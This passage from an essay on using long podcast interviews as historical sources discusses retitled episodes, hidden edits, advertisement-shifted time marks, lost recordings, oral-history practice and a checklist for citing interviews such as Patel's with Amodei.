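The order of the titles is clearer for Amodei's 2023 interview. It was still titled *Scaling, Alignment, & AI Progress* on the show's page in December 2024 and in Apple's listing of the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. By January 2026, the platform Global Player listed it as *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. The later title does not mention alignment, although the episode still has a chapter on it. The description, in which Patel calls Amodei "hilarious", stayed the same.

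When Patel interviewed Sutskever in 2023, he welcomed him to The Lunar Society, now called the Dwarkesh Podcast.

### Cuts, advertisements and missing files

A recording is a better source than a transcript, but it may not contain the whole conversation. A host can cut an answer that is dull or that the guest asks to have removed, and listeners rarely notice the cut in audio. In video, a jump in the picture can reveal a cut, but an editor can hide it by switching cameras.

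Producers also rearrange material. The podcast version of the Davos session came out some weeks after the event and opens with Amodei saying that AI will help to cure cancer, before the host has introduced him. A historian who quoted that clip without finding it in the session itself would not know what question he was answering. The Forum had also posted the session on YouTube, so the clip is easy to check.

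Advertisements cause trouble for anyone citing a time mark. Many podcast companies insert them into the audio when a listener downloads the file, and choose them according to the listener's country and the date. Two people can therefore have copies of different lengths:

time in the downloaded file = time in the recording without advertisements + length of the advertisements before that point

If a guest gives a forecast 50 minutes into an interview, not counting advertisements, a listener whose copy has three one-minute advertisements before the forecast will hear it at 53:00, and one whose copy has two half-minute advertisements will hear it at 51:00. A researcher can find the offset between two copies by locating the same phrase in both and subtracting one time from the other. Patel's page lists the chapter on the spread of AI as starting at 12:36, and the machine transcript puts his first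 words in that chapter at 12:34, so the times are nearly interchangeable for that part of the interview.

A publisher can also replace an audio file without changing the episode's title or date. This makes it possible to fix bad sound, but also allows a company to remove an embarrassing sentence without telling anyone. A listener who notices the change can't prove it unless someone kept the earlier file.

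Sometimes a whole recording disappears. In February 2022, about 70 episodes of The Joe Rogan Experience vanished from Spotify, which then had exclusive rights to the show. After that, people could check what the guests had said only if they had a copy of the episode rather than just a link to it.

### What oral historians do differently

The Oral History Association, the professional body in the United States, recommends steps that would prevent many of these problems. It advises interviewers to explain the project and get the speaker's informed consent, usually with a signed release that sets out how others may use the recording. It also advises them to keep a record of how they prepared and what happened at the interview, let the speaker review the result, and place the recording in an archive that will preserve it.

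| | Oral history | Long podcast interview |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A signed release, kept with the recording | Terms between show and guest, seldom public |
| Preparation | An interviewer's file | Research notes that the host usually keeps to himself |
| Speaker's review | Part of the process | Listeners seldom know whether it took place |
| Storage | An archive | The show's host and platforms such as YouTube |

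An interviewer's file would be especially valuable for the AI interviews because it could show whether the guest had seen the questions, which subjects he had ruled out, and when the conversation took place. Patel's research notes would also help explain why he used different approaches when he asked Amodei and Sutskever to name a date.

However, a chief executive who could correct his transcript before an archive accepted it would probably show it to his lawyers, and some of the most useful remarks might be cut. To preserve them, archivists can keep the original recording alongside the corrected text, and close the recording to the public for some years if necessary.

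Oral historians haven't always kept their recordings. Columbia University's oral history office, which opened in 1948, at first erased many of its tapes after transcribing them and treated the transcript, with the speaker's corrections, as the record. Later historians regretted this. Portelli and others insisted that the sound mattered, because people can't hear the speaker in a transcript.

Patel calls his own work "oral history." *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025*, which he wrote with Gavin Leech, came out in 2025 from Stripe Press, the publishing arm of Collison's company. It presents edited excerpts from the interviews, arranged by subject, with explanations of technical terms. This makes it easy to compare several people's views on scaling, but it separates their answers from the conversations that led to them. The excerpts are also a further selection from transcripts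 that were already edited.

*The Scaling Era* calls itself an oral history, and the label is fair in the popular sense. Studs Terkel, the Chicago broadcaster, also built his oral histories from edited interviews and cut many of his own questions. Archives in Chicago hold a large collection of his recordings, so researchers can check much of his work against the tapes. Readers of *The Scaling Era* can check it against the podcast episodes as long as they stay online, and should quote from the episodes rather than the book.

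### Who keeps copies

Jeremy Morris and Eric Hoyt, media scholars at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, have argued for years that people shouldn't assume podcasts are being saved just because they are easy to copy. They worry that feeds go dead, hosting bills go unpaid and shows move behind a company's paywall, often before archivists notice them. They run PodcastRE, a research database that collects podcast audio and feed information, and they edited *Saving New Sounds* (2021), a book about preserving podcasts and writing their history.

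A podcast feed's information, such as episode titles and descriptions, is as useful as the audio for studying AI forecasts. Dated copies of Patel's feed would show when the title "The highest-stakes financial model in history" changed to "We are near the end of the exponential", and whether anyone edited the description.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, stores dated copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine, including many show pages and transcripts. The Wayback Machine is less reliable for recordings, because it often saves a page without the audio or video in its player. People can upload recordings to the Archive separately, but copyright owners may ask for their removal.

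Some national libraries, including the Library of Congress and the National Library of New Zealand, collect selected podcasts. This is reasonable given how many shows exist, but a researcher can't assume that a library has a particular episode. The AI companies could solve much of the problem cheaply by depositing the unedited recordings of their leaders' interviews, if the shows agreed. Until then, anyone writing about an interview should keep a private copy of the audio and note the download date.

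### Citing an interview

A citation needs enough detail for another person to find the same words and hear them in context. The following steps are enough for most interviews.

1. Give the recording date and the publication date separately. If the show doesn't give a recording date, look for clues in the conversation. Amodei told Patel how much revenue Anthropic had added in January, and the episode came out on 13 February, so they probably talked in late January or early February.
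2. Name the version: video, audio file, edited transcript or machine transcript. Include the title on the day of access, any other title, and the length of the recording.
3. Give a time mark, preferably from the video, since advertisements can shift the times in an audio file. Add a few distinctive words that a reader can search for.
4. Listen to the passage and correct the quotation by ear, starting at least a minute before it. Keep any hedge next to a date or a probability, even if it looks like a filler.
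5. Quote or summarise the question as well as the answer, and say who introduced terms such as "AGI".
6. Save the audio, the transcript and the description, with the date of each copy.

For Amodei's ten-year forecast, a working note might read as follows before anyone has listened to the passage:

The Dwarkesh Podcast published Dwarkesh Patel's 142-minute interview with Dario Amodei on 13 February 2026. It was probably recorded in late January or early February, but the date is unknown. The episode is titled "We are near the end of the exponential" and is also listed as "The highest-stakes financial model in history". At 12:34, Patel brings up AGI and asks why it is one year away and not ten. In the answer that begins at 13:14, Amodei puts the probability of his "country of geniuses" within ten years at "like 90%". This wording comes from a machine transcript, and the edited transcript omits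 "like". The wording still needs to be checked by ear.
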